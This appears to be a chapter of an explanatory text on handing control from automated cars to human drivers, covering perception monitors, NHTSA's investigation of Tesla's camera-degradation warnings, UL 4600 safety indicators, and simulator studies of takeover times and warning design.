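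Accuracy is a poor guide here because a monitor that never gave a warning would be right in 99.99% of minutes. If TUM's 85% meant that the monitor classified 85% of both dangerous and ordinary minutes correctly, and trouble were as rare as in the example, only about one warning in 1,800 would be necessary. TUM's result is still useful because it shows that some signs of trouble appear seven seconds ahead, but it does not show that a car could issue a takeover request on every such sign.

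Engineers can combine two monitors, each as good as the one in the example. The table assumes that their mistakes are independent.

| When the car issues a request | Share of trouble caught | False requests in 10,000 minutes | Share of requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor warns | 95% | 100 | 0.9% |
| Either of two monitors warns | 99.75% | 199 | 0.5% |
| Both monitors warn | 90.25% | 1 | 47% |

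Requiring both monitors to agree removes nearly all the false takeover requests but misses about twice as much trouble. These figures assume that the monitors fail independently, which is doubtful because the same conditions can affect both, as fog can affect both the car and its driver. Reflections on a wet road could cause both monitors to raise the same false alarm, and glare could cause both to miss the same lorry.

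False alarms also do less harm if the first response is mild. A car whose sensors reach 60 metres ahead, and which takes one second to respond and brakes at 8 m/s², can stop within that distance from 86 km/h. Slowing to that speed from 100 km/h for a patch of mist that turns out to be thin delays the trip by a few seconds, so false alarms can be acceptable much more often than if the monitor interrupted the driver each time.

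### Tesla's monitor for degraded cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system in millions of cars on the road, is the best-documented case of a system with a monitor whose reliability is in doubt. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

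The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. The first stage, PE24031, covered about 2.4 million cars and ended in March 2026 with NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

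Glare that hides the vehicle ahead from the driving software can also stop the monitor from detecting that anything is hidden. The system then fails without warning the driver, even when the driver's own view is clear.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

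The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. In a separate NHTSA (2025) audit of late crash reports, Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed. The Office of US Senator Markey adds that Tesla may receive no data from a crash severe enough to destroy the car's data link, which would make the worst crashes the most likely to be missing from the count.

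On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering 3,203,754 cars. The agency is concerned about the updated monitor as well as the original, and it is examining six more incidents. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains that NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. The upgrade does not mean that NHTSA has found the cars defective.

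Tesla says the driver is responsible for watching the road. KSL's *US agency raises concerns about Tesla Full Self-Driving social media posts* reports that Tesla told NHTSA its owner's manual and other materials say the car is not autonomous and the driver must stay vigilant. Tesla has also said publicly that a technique it calls direct photon counting, which works from the camera's raw light readings, eliminates the loss of vision from glare. Tesla is right about the driver's responsibility under the rules for a Level 2 car. But a monitor that warns of blinded cameras is only useful if drivers sometimes need the warning, so Tesla's decision to build one weakens the argument that vigilance is enough.

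Tesla's advertising weakens it further. In its July letter *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla to account for 15 public statements, including Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". NHTSA also says that a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and asks why. A driver who is looking away cannot notice a silent alert. Tesla may have been trying to make frequent false alarms less annoying, but it has not published its reasons.

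NHTSA's questions are a good specification for evaluating any monitor. The agency asks how long the system takes to detect fog or glare after it first appears, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how long after the alert it switches off. It also asks for counts of correct warnings, false alarms and missed cases, and whether changes that reduced needless braking in poor visibility caused the system to miss more real hazards.

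Outsiders may never see the answers. Tesla asked NHTSA in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) to keep the marked parts of an earlier response secret forever, saying competitors could learn from them. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the 24 new answers, including those on individual crashes, driver alerts and false alarms, from 12 August to 23 September. NHTSA has not since announced a recall or the end of the investigation.

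### Tracking assumptions across a fleet

A monitor in one car has a few seconds to notice a problem, while a manufacturer can spend weeks studying the records of thousands of cars and find problems that no single car could detect. UL 4600, a US standard for the safety of autonomous products, calls for safety performance indicators for this purpose. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold for a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the manufacturer has to repair the safety case or the car, even if nobody has been hurt.

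Unlike ordinary performance figures, these indicators are each tied to a claim in the safety case. No safety argument fails if average braking smoothness gets slightly worse. But suppose the safety case claims that the car recognises a stationary vehicle from at least 194 metres in all but one encounter in 1,000. The cars can log the distance at which they first recognise each stationary vehicle. If a stationary lorry first appears in the log at 90 metres, it was there all along, so engineers can tell afterwards that the car recognised it late, even though the car couldn't detect this at the time.

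In an invented example, the claim allows 50 late recognitions in 50,000 encounters, and chance would move that number up or down by about 7. If the fleet logs 140, the claim is false. If 110 of those happened with the sun low ahead, the engineers also know to investigate low sun first. The analysis has to exclude cases where a bend or another vehicle hid the lorry, because the camera could not have recognised it sooner.

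A manufacturer can also use indicators to track how well the monitor works, such as the share of takeover requests that were necessary and the share that came at least seven seconds before the limit. An indicator based on the monitor's alarms would miss silent failures, in which the monitor raises no alarm. To find those failures, the manufacturer needs other evidence, such as cases in which the driver braked suddenly without a takeover request, or recordings that engineers check by hand.

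Monitoring depends heavily on record-keeping, as Tesla's data problems show. An indicator such as "drivers receive at least seven seconds' warning before the cameras become unreliable" could have revealed the pattern in the nine crashes early, using the many more drives in which blinded cameras did not lead to a crash. But a company that cannot uniformly identify crashes that happened while its system was engaged will struggle to find the near misses.

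Engineers can use indicators to find a false assumption only after some cars have driven with it. This is acceptable for small errors that show up in the fleet before they cause a serious crash. It is a poor way to learn how long drivers take to return to the wheel, because in the lorry example the claim that they brake hard within 5.3 seconds has to be right on the first day of sales. Engineers need to measure this time before a fleet exists, which is why so much of the research on takeovers has used driving simulators.

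## Simulator experiments on how long drivers need

In the standard takeover experiment, a driver sits at a real wheel and pedals, surrounded by screens, while a simulated system drives along a motorway. After several minutes of reading or playing a game, the driver hears a tone, often because a crashed car blocks the lane ahead. The researchers record when the driver looks up, touches the wheel, and first steers or brakes.

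After the tone, the driver has to look up, free their hands, reach the controls, understand the scene, decide, act and then steady the car. Some of these steps overlap, since people can look at the road while reaching for the wheel.

Takeover time ends when the driver acts. Researchers often define this as turning the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal 10% of the way down, because smaller movements may be accidental. A driver who has pressed the pedal only 10% of the way is not yet braking hard, so in the lorry example a takeover time of exactly 5.3 seconds would be slightly too late. Takeover time also excludes the time the driver needs to settle afterwards, and a driver can act without understanding the scene.

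### Five seconds or seven

Many later experiments borrowed their time budget or thresholds from *“Take over!”* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013). The researchers had 32 BMW employees, with an average age of 28, travel at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway in a moving simulator while doing a visually demanding task on a tablet. They told the employees that the system was flawless and that they did not need to watch the road unless it prompted them to take over.

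After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved and revealed a crash blocking the lane. The tone sounded at the same moment, five or seven seconds before the car would have hit the crash. Another 13 employees drove the same road by hand, with no tone. Gold and colleagues left out four of the automated drives because the driver had paid extra attention to the scene, which left 15 drivers in the five-second group and 13 in the seven-second group.

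Drivers given five seconds to take over first braked after 2.06 seconds on average, and those given seven after 3.10. They started steering later, after 2.27 and 3.65 seconds. But three of the drivers given five seconds stopped completely when they didn't need to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. This caused no collisions because the next lane was always empty, but on a real road they could have hit a car in their blind spot.

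To see how close each driver came to the limit of the tyres' grip, the researchers also measured peak acceleration, combining braking and cornering. It averaged 6.81 m/s² when drivers had five seconds to take over and 5.67 m/s² when they had seven. With so few drivers, that difference could easily be due to chance. The difference from manual driving was clearer, as people who had been driving all along averaged only 2.89 and 1.78 m/s². On the wet road of the earlier example, where the tyres can provide only 4 m/s², the average manoeuvre after a takeover would have been impossible with either time budget.

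Takeover studies have since commonly given drivers seven seconds, but Gold and colleagues did not show that this was enough. Even with seven seconds, drivers returning from the tablet handled the car more roughly than manual drivers who had five seconds, although the comparison rests on only five manual drivers.

### How long steering takes to settle

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied what happens after the driver regains control. In a simulator at the University of Leeds, people travelled along a motorway at 70 mph with the automation on. It switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. The driver then had to drive by hand for at least a minute. The published results cover 37 drivers, although the paper's counts (46 who finished, 12 with missing data) do not match that number.

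Drivers made few steering corrections in the first ten seconds, then many more, and the car wandered more within its lane. Steering became steady only after 35 to 40 seconds, in which time a car at 70 mph travels more than a kilometre. When the automation had switched off because the driver was looking away, the driver's gaze also kept wandering for up to 40 seconds. It was steadier when the automation switched off at regular six-minute intervals, which drivers could anticipate.

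Merat and colleagues concluded that drivers need about 40 seconds to regain adequate, stable control. They also took the lack of steering activity in the first ten seconds to mean that drivers had not yet resumed control. That may be right, but there was probably little to correct, because the automation had left the car in the middle of its lane on a road with only gentle curves. The drivers also had no advance takeover request and no obstacle to avoid, so the ten seconds are not comparable with the two or three seconds that Gold and colleagues measured. These conditions do not explain the later unsteadiness as easily. It suggests that a driver who swerves around a lorry four seconds after the tone does so long before their steering has settled.

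### When nothing is urgent

Most takeovers on a motorway would happen without a crash ahead, such as when a car nears its exit and can ask the driver to take over well in advance. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers take when they are under no time pressure. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, describes the experiment in detail. Twenty-six drivers made one trip watching the system and another reading *National Geographic*. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice asked them to take control or hand it back. The researchers had told them to comply only when they felt it was safe.

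| Before the request | Median | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the system | 4.57 s | 1.98 s | 25.75 s |
| Reading a magazine | 6.06 s | 3.18 s | 20.99 s |

Part of the difference from Gold's results comes from the method. In this simulator, a takeover was complete only when the driver pressed a button on a tablet in the centre console, which takes longer than touching a pedal. But the button does not explain why one takeover took about two seconds and the slowest, by a driver who had no magazine to put down, took nearly 26.

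In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton concluded that the challenge is "accommodating the full range of response times". A car can easily do this for a planned motorway exit by requesting the handover a minute early. It cannot give that much warning of a lorry that its sensors first detect at 194 metres.

### What makes drivers slower

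*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies gave 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

Such different experiments are hard to compare, so Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates the effect of each condition while holding the others constant. In the baseline, a Level 3 car uses a sound to request a takeover in an urgent situation with no other traffic to consider, while the driver is looking at something they are not holding.

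| Condition | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| Driver must consider other traffic | 2.58 s |
| Driver has no visual task | 1.95 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |
| Level 2 car | 1.62 s |

The model uses the logarithm of takeover time, so the effects multiply. Holding a device raises takeover time by 26%, and traffic raises it by 20%. If a book counts as a handheld device, the reader approaching the lorry in traffic has an estimated mean takeover time of 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20, or about 3.25 seconds.

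Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which is better evidence of cause and effect. Handheld devices added 1.33 seconds on average, more than the model's estimate. A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. In a separate experiment, they had found that moving the arms from the task to the controls took longer than perceiving and understanding the request. They recommend that drivers hold nothing if an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest that a mounted screen could be safer. Gold and colleagues had found no significant difference between a handheld tablet and one in the console, but with 28 drivers they could have missed a real difference.

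Shi and Bengler (2022), who treat a takeover as a switch from one task to another, likewise found longer times after activities that occupy the hands or block the view of the road. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites evidence that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet into position changes little from one road situation to another. Busy traffic therefore probably slows mostly how drivers understand the situation and decide what to do, and a mounted screen would not help with either.

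Experience also had a large effect, with people taking over about a second faster the second time than the first. Age had no consistent effect, even though some experiments compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. Older people have slower reflexes, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may take over promptly out of caution or become less absorbed in the other task. The question remains open. Liang and colleagues list one experiment in which older readers took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61, and another in which age made no clear difference.

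### Why drivers with more time take longer

In experiments that compared a short time budget with a long one, drivers with the longer budget took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to take over. Zhang and colleagues distinguish how fast a driver can act from how fast the driver wants to act. People who see that they have time check their mirrors and adjust their position in the seat before they take the wheel, so the delay doesn't mean that a longer warning makes them less able to respond.

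Drivers given more time to take over don't use all of it before acting. In Gold's experiment, they made their first deliberate input after 2.10 seconds when they had five seconds and after 2.89 seconds when they had seven, according to figures that Liang and colleagues collected. Of the two extra seconds, drivers used about 0.8 before acting and had about 1.2 more for the manoeuvre itself.

Short time budgets also make drivers look quicker by cutting off the slowest times. If the car reaches the obstacle after five seconds, no experiment can record a takeover time of six. Zhang and colleagues add that researchers exclude drivers who never react from the average.

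A takeover time measured with one time budget may not hold for another. Drivers can also pace themselves only if they can judge the urgency. In the earlier fog example, a fast monitor gave the driver 7.1 seconds to start braking hard for a lorry that was still out of sight. A driver who looks up and sees only fog might take over at the pace of Eriksson and Stanton's readers, half of whom needed more than six seconds, and then might not brake at all.

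### How much time is enough

Drivers take over more slowly when they have longer time budgets, but it is less clear that they also drive better. Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined 51 experiments and looked at the quality of takeovers as well as their speed. They studied only Level 3, while Zhang and colleagues had included Level 2. Weaver and DeLucia found that non-driving tasks made takeovers worse, especially tasks that use the same abilities as driving, such as reading, which requires sight. They found only weak evidence that shorter budgets made takeovers worse.

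A short time budget may still be unsafe, even though the evidence of harm is weak. Many experiments compared budgets only a few seconds apart, with a few dozen drivers, and drivers given extra time used part of it before acting. Weaver and DeLucia themselves recommend giving drivers more time.

To find out how much time drivers need to take over, Liang and colleagues collected the recommendations of 11 experiments, which range from 5 to 15 seconds. The table shows six of them.

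| Budgets tested | Speed | Mean takeover times | Recommended budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 7 s | 97 km/h | 1.75 and 1.79 s | 7 s |
| 4.5 and 7.5 s | 72 km/h | 2.07 and 1.91 s | 7.5 s |
| 5 and 7 s | 120 km/h | 2.10 and 2.89 s | At least 7 s |
| 4 and 8 s | 110 km/h | 2.28 and 2.80 s | 8 s |
| 5, 8 and 10 s | 64 km/h | 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 s | At least 8 s |
| 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 60 km/h | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s | 15 s |

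In eight of the 11 experiments, the recommended time budget is at least as long as the longest one the researchers tested. Comparing four seconds with seven can show that seven is better, but not that it is enough. The recommendations therefore depend heavily on which budgets the researchers tested.

Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times from the recommended time budgets and got an average remainder of 6.0 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They call the remainder a buffer, meaning time for the driver to carry out the manoeuvre and steady the car after first acting. If the budget covered only the takeover time, the driver would have no time left to avoid a collision. The average buffer is only as reliable as the recommendations used to calculate it, and it falls to 5.3 seconds without the one experiment that recommended 15 seconds, but that is still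 twice the average takeover time.

The 2.65 and 6.0 seconds add up to 8.65 seconds, so at 100 km/h the car would have to detect the lorry from 240 metres away instead of 194. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier review that settled on ten seconds, a figure that also appears in approval rules.

In their review, Liang and colleagues hypothesize that the outcome improves as drivers get more time to take over, reaches a peak and then declines gently, because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. They give no numbers for this curve, and their outcome includes comfort and efficiency as well as safety. In one experiment they cite, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. They propose adapting the time to the driver and the situation.

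### Fast takeovers and good ones

A driver who swerves after two seconds without looking scores better on takeover time than one who checks the mirror and swerves after three. Zhang and colleagues warn that a short takeover time can be a sign of danger, because people act fastest when a crash is close. In several of the experiments they reviewed, drivers responded quickly but braked or steered severely when they had little time or were mentally busy. They conclude that a low average takeover time should not necessarily be a design goal.

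Researchers measure takeover quality in many ways, including collisions, peak acceleration, how far the car wanders in its lane, and the smallest time to collision (how soon the cars would hit if neither changed speed). Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Standardized Metrics for Measuring Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, examined 107 relevant papers and excluded 21 because they reported no objective measure of quality. Liang and colleagues found 38 different measures of takeover outcomes and no accepted standard.

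The measures can also contradict each other. A driver who brakes as hard as possible keeps a large time to collision with the lorry and scores well on that measure, but the car behind may then run into them. Most experiments record only what happens between the driver and the obstacle ahead, so a panic stop can count as a success.

### The slowest drivers

The driver who is reading in the lorry example has an estimated mean takeover time of 3.25 seconds, well below the 5.3 seconds available. But crashes happen to the drivers who take much longer than the mean. Takeover times are skewed, with most drivers taking similar times and a few taking much longer. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and the spread rise together (a correlation of 0.82), so a task that slows the average driver usually delays the slowest drivers by more.

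The share of drivers who take too long depends on how the response times are distributed. As an illustration, we can combine the mean of 3.25 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, which is typical of the dense-traffic results that Liang and colleagues list. Then 4% of drivers would take longer than 5.3 seconds if the times followed a symmetrical bell curve, and about 6% would if they followed the skewed log-normal curve that Eriksson used for his own data. Either way, about one in 20 drivers who had been reading would fail to brake in time, even if pressing the pedal fully took no time.

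The two curves differ far more at the extreme. One driver in 1,000 takes longer than 7.0 seconds on the symmetrical curve and longer than 9.2 seconds on the log-normal curve. Adding 1.7 seconds for a hard stop gives time budgets of 8.7 and 10.9 seconds, so at 100 km/h the car would have to detect the lorry from about 240 or 300 metres away. An experiment with 28 drivers cannot show which curve is right, because it will probably include nobody from the slowest 1%.

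Designers of seats and controls traditionally aim to fit 90% of people, leaving out the 5% at each extreme. This approach is more dangerous for takeover budgets, because a driver who needs more time than the budget allows may hit a lorry rather than just have an uncomfortable seat. Curves fitted to alert volunteers may not account for some of the slowest drivers, since a driver who has fallen asleep could take a minute to respond or never respond. Zhang and colleagues say their averages are not suitable for deciding what budget is safe.

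### What a simulator leaves out

Participants in a simulator know that a crash can't kill them, and Zhang and colleagues think this could make them slower to respond than they would be on a road. Other features of the experiments make people faster. Gold's participants had become familiar with the takeover request in a practice drive, and Eriksson and Stanton's heard one every minute or two. Drivers who could anticipate a request were about half a second faster in the studies Zhang and colleagues compared. Of those 129 studies, 92 tested the same people in more than one condition, so many of the recorded times come from drivers who had already taken over at least once that day.

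These errors work in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The owner of a Level 3 car might go for months without an urgent request to take over, and could become trusting or drowsy in a way that a 14-minute simulator drive can't reproduce. That condition is the one that worried Bainbridge. Experiments also usually assign drivers one task, while people at leisure move between their phone, a sandwich and the view. *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* (2025) let drivers choose their activities and found that how they switched between them helped predict how well they took over.

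The quality of the simulator affects takeover time less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in average takeover time between simple desktop simulators and expensive moving ones. But in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, a review of 36 papers, Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) found that simpler experiments gave shorter takeover times and fewer crashes. The participants also differ, since universities with simple simulators tend to recruit students and carmakers often test their own staff.

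Researchers distinguish relative validity, where a simulator gets the direction of an effect right, from absolute validity, where it also gets the size right. The evidence for relative validity is stronger. A finding that handheld tasks slow people down will probably hold on the road, but a figure such as 3.10 seconds may not. The lorry example depends on absolute figures, because a half-second error at 100 km/h means the car travels another 14 metres.

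### Three thousand takeovers

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one driver in 1,000 fails to take over safely, a carmaker needs about 3,000 takeovers without a failure, by the 3/r rule used for mileage. If one driver fails, it needs about 4,700 in total.

The 129 studies averaged 35 participants each, and many had about 20. If all 13 of Gold's drivers with seven seconds had taken over perfectly, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 21%. With 35 drivers and no failures, it could be as high as 8%. Reaching 3,000 drivers would take about 85 experiments of average size, all with the same car, time budget, task and hazard. Zhang's collection includes 4,556 people, but they faced different hazards with different time budgets, so researchers can't pool their results as one test.

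Repeating the test on the same people does not solve the problem. Eriksson and Stanton's 26 drivers each made 12 takeovers in each condition, or roughly 300 per condition, but an unusually slow driver is likely to be slow all 12 times, and everyone has some practice after the first takeover. The rule requires independent trials, so the carmaker needs 3,000 different people, each surprised once. Testing eight people a day in one simulator would take 375 days.

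Even a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean 200 failed takeovers a year if 100,000 owners each faced two urgent requests annually. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would require testing about 300,000 people.

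## Experiments on the design of the takeover request

Comparing two designs takes far fewer drivers than showing that either one is safe. If a vibrating seat brings people back to the wheel a quarter of a second sooner than a tone, an experiment with a few dozen volunteers can detect the difference, because each volunteer can try both. Most experiments on takeover requests work this way. They can rank the designs, but they are too small to rule out that the best one fails one driver in 50.

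### Before the request

A driver who has been reading for twenty minutes should be able to tell at a glance whether the car is still driving itself. In one Munich simulator, the dashboard had an icon for each of five states: automation unavailable, available, active, "please monitor" and "take over". The monitoring icon means that the system's estimate of the road ahead has become less certain. The car keeps driving, and a gong and a voice prompt the driver only to look up. A gauge could show the same uncertainty continuously, but a driver who is reading would not see it move.

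Thirty-eight drivers played games on a handheld tablet while the car approached zebra crossings at 50 km/h. In one session, they got a monitoring request 12 seconds before each crossing, and a takeover request five seconds before it if pedestrians stepped out. In another, they got only the takeover request. With the monitoring request, drivers began braking 1.86 seconds after the takeover request instead of 2.30, and on average their hands were already on the wheel when the takeover request came. At 100 km/h, a car travels 12 metres in the time saved.

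In the last session, the car gave the monitoring request but no takeover request, although pedestrians were crossing. Three of the 38 drivers hit them. All three had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and they said afterwards that they had been relying on the takeover request. Reliable takeover requests may therefore make it more dangerous when the car fails to give one, because drivers learn to respond to the tone instead of to what they see on the road.

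*Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* describes an experiment on how early the first warning should come. Thirty-two young drivers played Tetris on a phone while the car drove at 100 km/h. A voice said "attention please" and later "take over please". The second message always came seven seconds before a hazard such as a broken-down truck.

| Gap between the messages | Hands on wheel, after the first message | Takeover time, after the second message |
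|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 3.30 s | 1.52 s |
| 5 s | 3.64 s | 1.15 s |
| 7 s | 4.37 s | 1.25 s |
| 9 s | 5.39 s | 1.52 s |

With a three-second gap between the messages, the average driver had not reached the wheel when the second one came. The researchers suspect that with a nine-second gap, drivers' attention had drifted again. The length of the gap made no clear difference to how roughly people drove. Nobody crashed, but there was no other traffic. The experiment had no group that received only one warning, so it can show which gap is best but not how much the first message helps.

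For the lorry on the motorway, a five-second gap means the first message must come 12 seconds, or 333 metres, before the lorry. The car's sensors recognise the lorry only at 194 metres. Another source, such as a traffic report or a message from a car further ahead, would therefore have to trigger a two-stage request.

When the end of automation is planned, as at a motorway exit, the car can alert the driver well in advance, and there is no good reason to give less than 30 seconds' notice. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* compares earlier findings on how much notice to give. Drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice and most safely with seven, but understood the situation best with 16 to 30. In *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover*, most drivers who received a monitoring request 30 seconds ahead looked at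 the road within half a second of the takeover prompt, compared with about two seconds without the request.

In a thesis on non-driving tasks, Wandtner found that an explicit alert before the takeover request also helped drivers manage those tasks. Tasks that involved looking at and holding an object harmed takeovers most, in line with Zhang and colleagues' finding on handheld devices. Drivers seemed to know this and were stricter about stopping such tasks than spoken ones. Abendroth found that takeovers also lasted longer after more mentally demanding activities. A carmaker can restrict films to a built-in screen and pause them at the takeover request, but it has no such control over printed books.

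### Sound, light and vibration

Petermeijer (2017) compared beeps, a vibrating seat and both together. The drivers were searching for circles on a tablet in the centre console when the request came, seven seconds before a stationary car at 120 km/h. Complete data from 21 of them gave these averages:

| Time after the request | Beeps | Vibration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touches the wheel | 1.83 s | 1.92 s | 1.67 s |
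| Turns it more than 2 degrees | 2.91 s | 2.90 s | 2.67 s |
| Changes lane | 5.22 s | 5.20 s | 4.96 s |

Drivers first touched the wheel a quarter of a second sooner with the combination than with vibration alone. By the time they changed lane, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. A better signal gets drivers' hands to the wheel sooner, but it doesn't remove their need to work out what to do.

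A visual signal alone is a poor choice, since a person looking at a book may not see it. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites two earlier experiments in which combined signals did best and a visual signal did worst. In another simulator experiment, 24 students took over after 1.63 to 1.71 seconds when the request included vibration and after 1.81 to 2.00 seconds when it did not. Sound alone was slowest in that experiment but about as fast as vibration in Petermeijer's. It is therefore unclear whether sound or vibration is faster, but adding a second channel rarely makes the request less effective. It also helps when loud music masks the sound or a thick coat masks the vibration.

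Some drivers cannot hear a warning tone. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (Chu, Lo and Huang, 2026) tested light, vibration and the two combined on 40 people, half of whom wore earplugs and headphones playing white noise. Light with vibration produced the fastest responses, and blocking participants' hearing made no significant difference. However, wearing earplugs for an experiment only approximates being deaf for years, and Chu and colleagues regard the study as a first step.

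It is less clear how urgent the sound should be. In preliminary tests for the *PADA-AD Test*, a standard procedure for assessing takeovers, reaction times differed between an urgent sound and a soft one, but the tests had only six and ten participants.

### Telling the driver what is wrong or what to do

A tone signals that the driver must act but doesn't indicate how. Eriksson, Stanton and colleagues tested whether a picture projected onto the road scene could help drivers decide what to do. Their 25 drivers were playing a game when the car, at 110 km/h, came within 12 seconds of a slow vehicle. A group of fast cars was approaching in the left lane. In half the cases the driver had room to pull out ahead of them, and in the rest had to brake and let them pass.

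The seat vibrated in all four conditions, and in three of them the driver also saw an image: a sphere around the slow vehicle, a "carpet" (green over a free lane, or a red barrier along an occupied one), or an arrow pointing left or backwards.

| Display | Waited when the lane was occupied | Pulled out in time when it was free | Braked needlessly when it was free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration only | 77% | 96% | 12% |
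| Sphere around the hazard | 79% | 87% | 33% |
| Carpet or barrier | 85% | 100% | 3% |
| Arrow | 84% | 100% | 7% |

None of the images made drivers look up or move the wheel sooner. The carpet and arrow improved the decision that followed and brought the typical lane change forward from 7.0 seconds to 5.5. Highlighting the hazard made drivers' responses worse, perhaps because they took the sphere as a sign of danger and braked. Drivers can see the lorry for themselves, but without the carpet or arrow they would have to check a mirror to see whether the next lane is clear.

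Even with the barrier or arrow, drivers pulled out in front of the fast cars about 15% of the time. The displays were also always correct, so the experiment did not test the effect of a wrong one. A green carpet over a lane containing an undetected motorcycle could be worse than no carpet.

Chu and colleagues compared takeover requests that gave a plain alert, an instruction such as an arrow towards the safer lane, or information about where another vehicle was approaching. When the requests combined light and vibration, the plain alert produced the fastest reactions but the most abrupt manoeuvres, and information produced the smoothest. They also describe two earlier experiments, with 24 and 21 people, which had conflicting results on whether drivers responded faster to instructions or information, though neither difference was statistically clear.

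Vibration seems to convey direction poorly unless drivers are told beforehand what it means. Petermeijer sent some signals from the left or right without telling drivers that the side might mean anything. Drivers passed the stationary car on the right in 13 of 126 takeovers after a signal from the right, and in 10 of 126 after one from the left. Nearly everyone overtook on the left, as German drivers normally do.

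### Judging whether the driver is ready

A camera facing the driver can measure head direction, gaze and eyelid closure, and can often see whether the hands are full. Gaze can be hard to measure reliably. Eriksson and colleagues had a three-camera eye tracker in their laboratory but analysed head movements instead, because the eye data were less robust. The three drivers who watched themselves hit pedestrians also show that a driver can look at the road without being ready to act. Crash investigators have also found failures in Ford's driver monitoring.

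Other sensors measure the driver's body. Heart rhythm and skin conductance change with stress and mental effort, and near-infrared light on the forehead can track blood flow in the brain. *DeepTake* (2020) is one of several attempts to predict takeover behaviour by combining different kinds of data. This is difficult because there are many things to infer. *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review of 34 studies, lists 23 factors that influence how well a driver understands the scene. Many of them, such as the traffic, are outside the driver's body.

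In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), 38 drivers each faced two hazards, a pedestrian who walked into the road and a crashed car blocking a lane. Before the takeover request, they were doing nothing, having a conversation or doing a spoken memory task. The researchers timed the manoeuvre from the driver's first input until the hazard was cleared.

The type of hazard affected drivers' responses much more than what they had been doing. With no task, the manoeuvre took about 15.1 seconds for the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for the crashed car. The conversation changed the time by 0.4 seconds and the memory task changed it by less than 0.1 seconds, and neither effect was statistically significant. Drivers also braked harder for the pedestrian, at an average of 3.3 m/s², compared with 2.1 m/s² for the crashed car.

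This result suggests that a car can better predict how long a manoeuvre will take by identifying the hazard than by measuring the driver's workload. The driver's state may still matter, however. Timing started only when the driver acted, so it missed any earlier delay, and the simulator recorded the car's motion only once a second, which is too coarse to detect small delays. Both tasks left the driver's eyes and hands free. A pedestrian who stops in the road also naturally takes longer to deal with than a parked wreck.

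The body signals were also hard to interpret. Drivers had fewer bursts of skin conductance during the memory task than when they were doing nothing, and afterwards they rated the takeover as less mentally demanding. A monitor that equated more arousal with more mental work would have ranked the memory task as less mental work than doing nothing. The researchers also lost the brain data of nine people because they had collected it incorrectly, and the wristband data of four because the device did not record.

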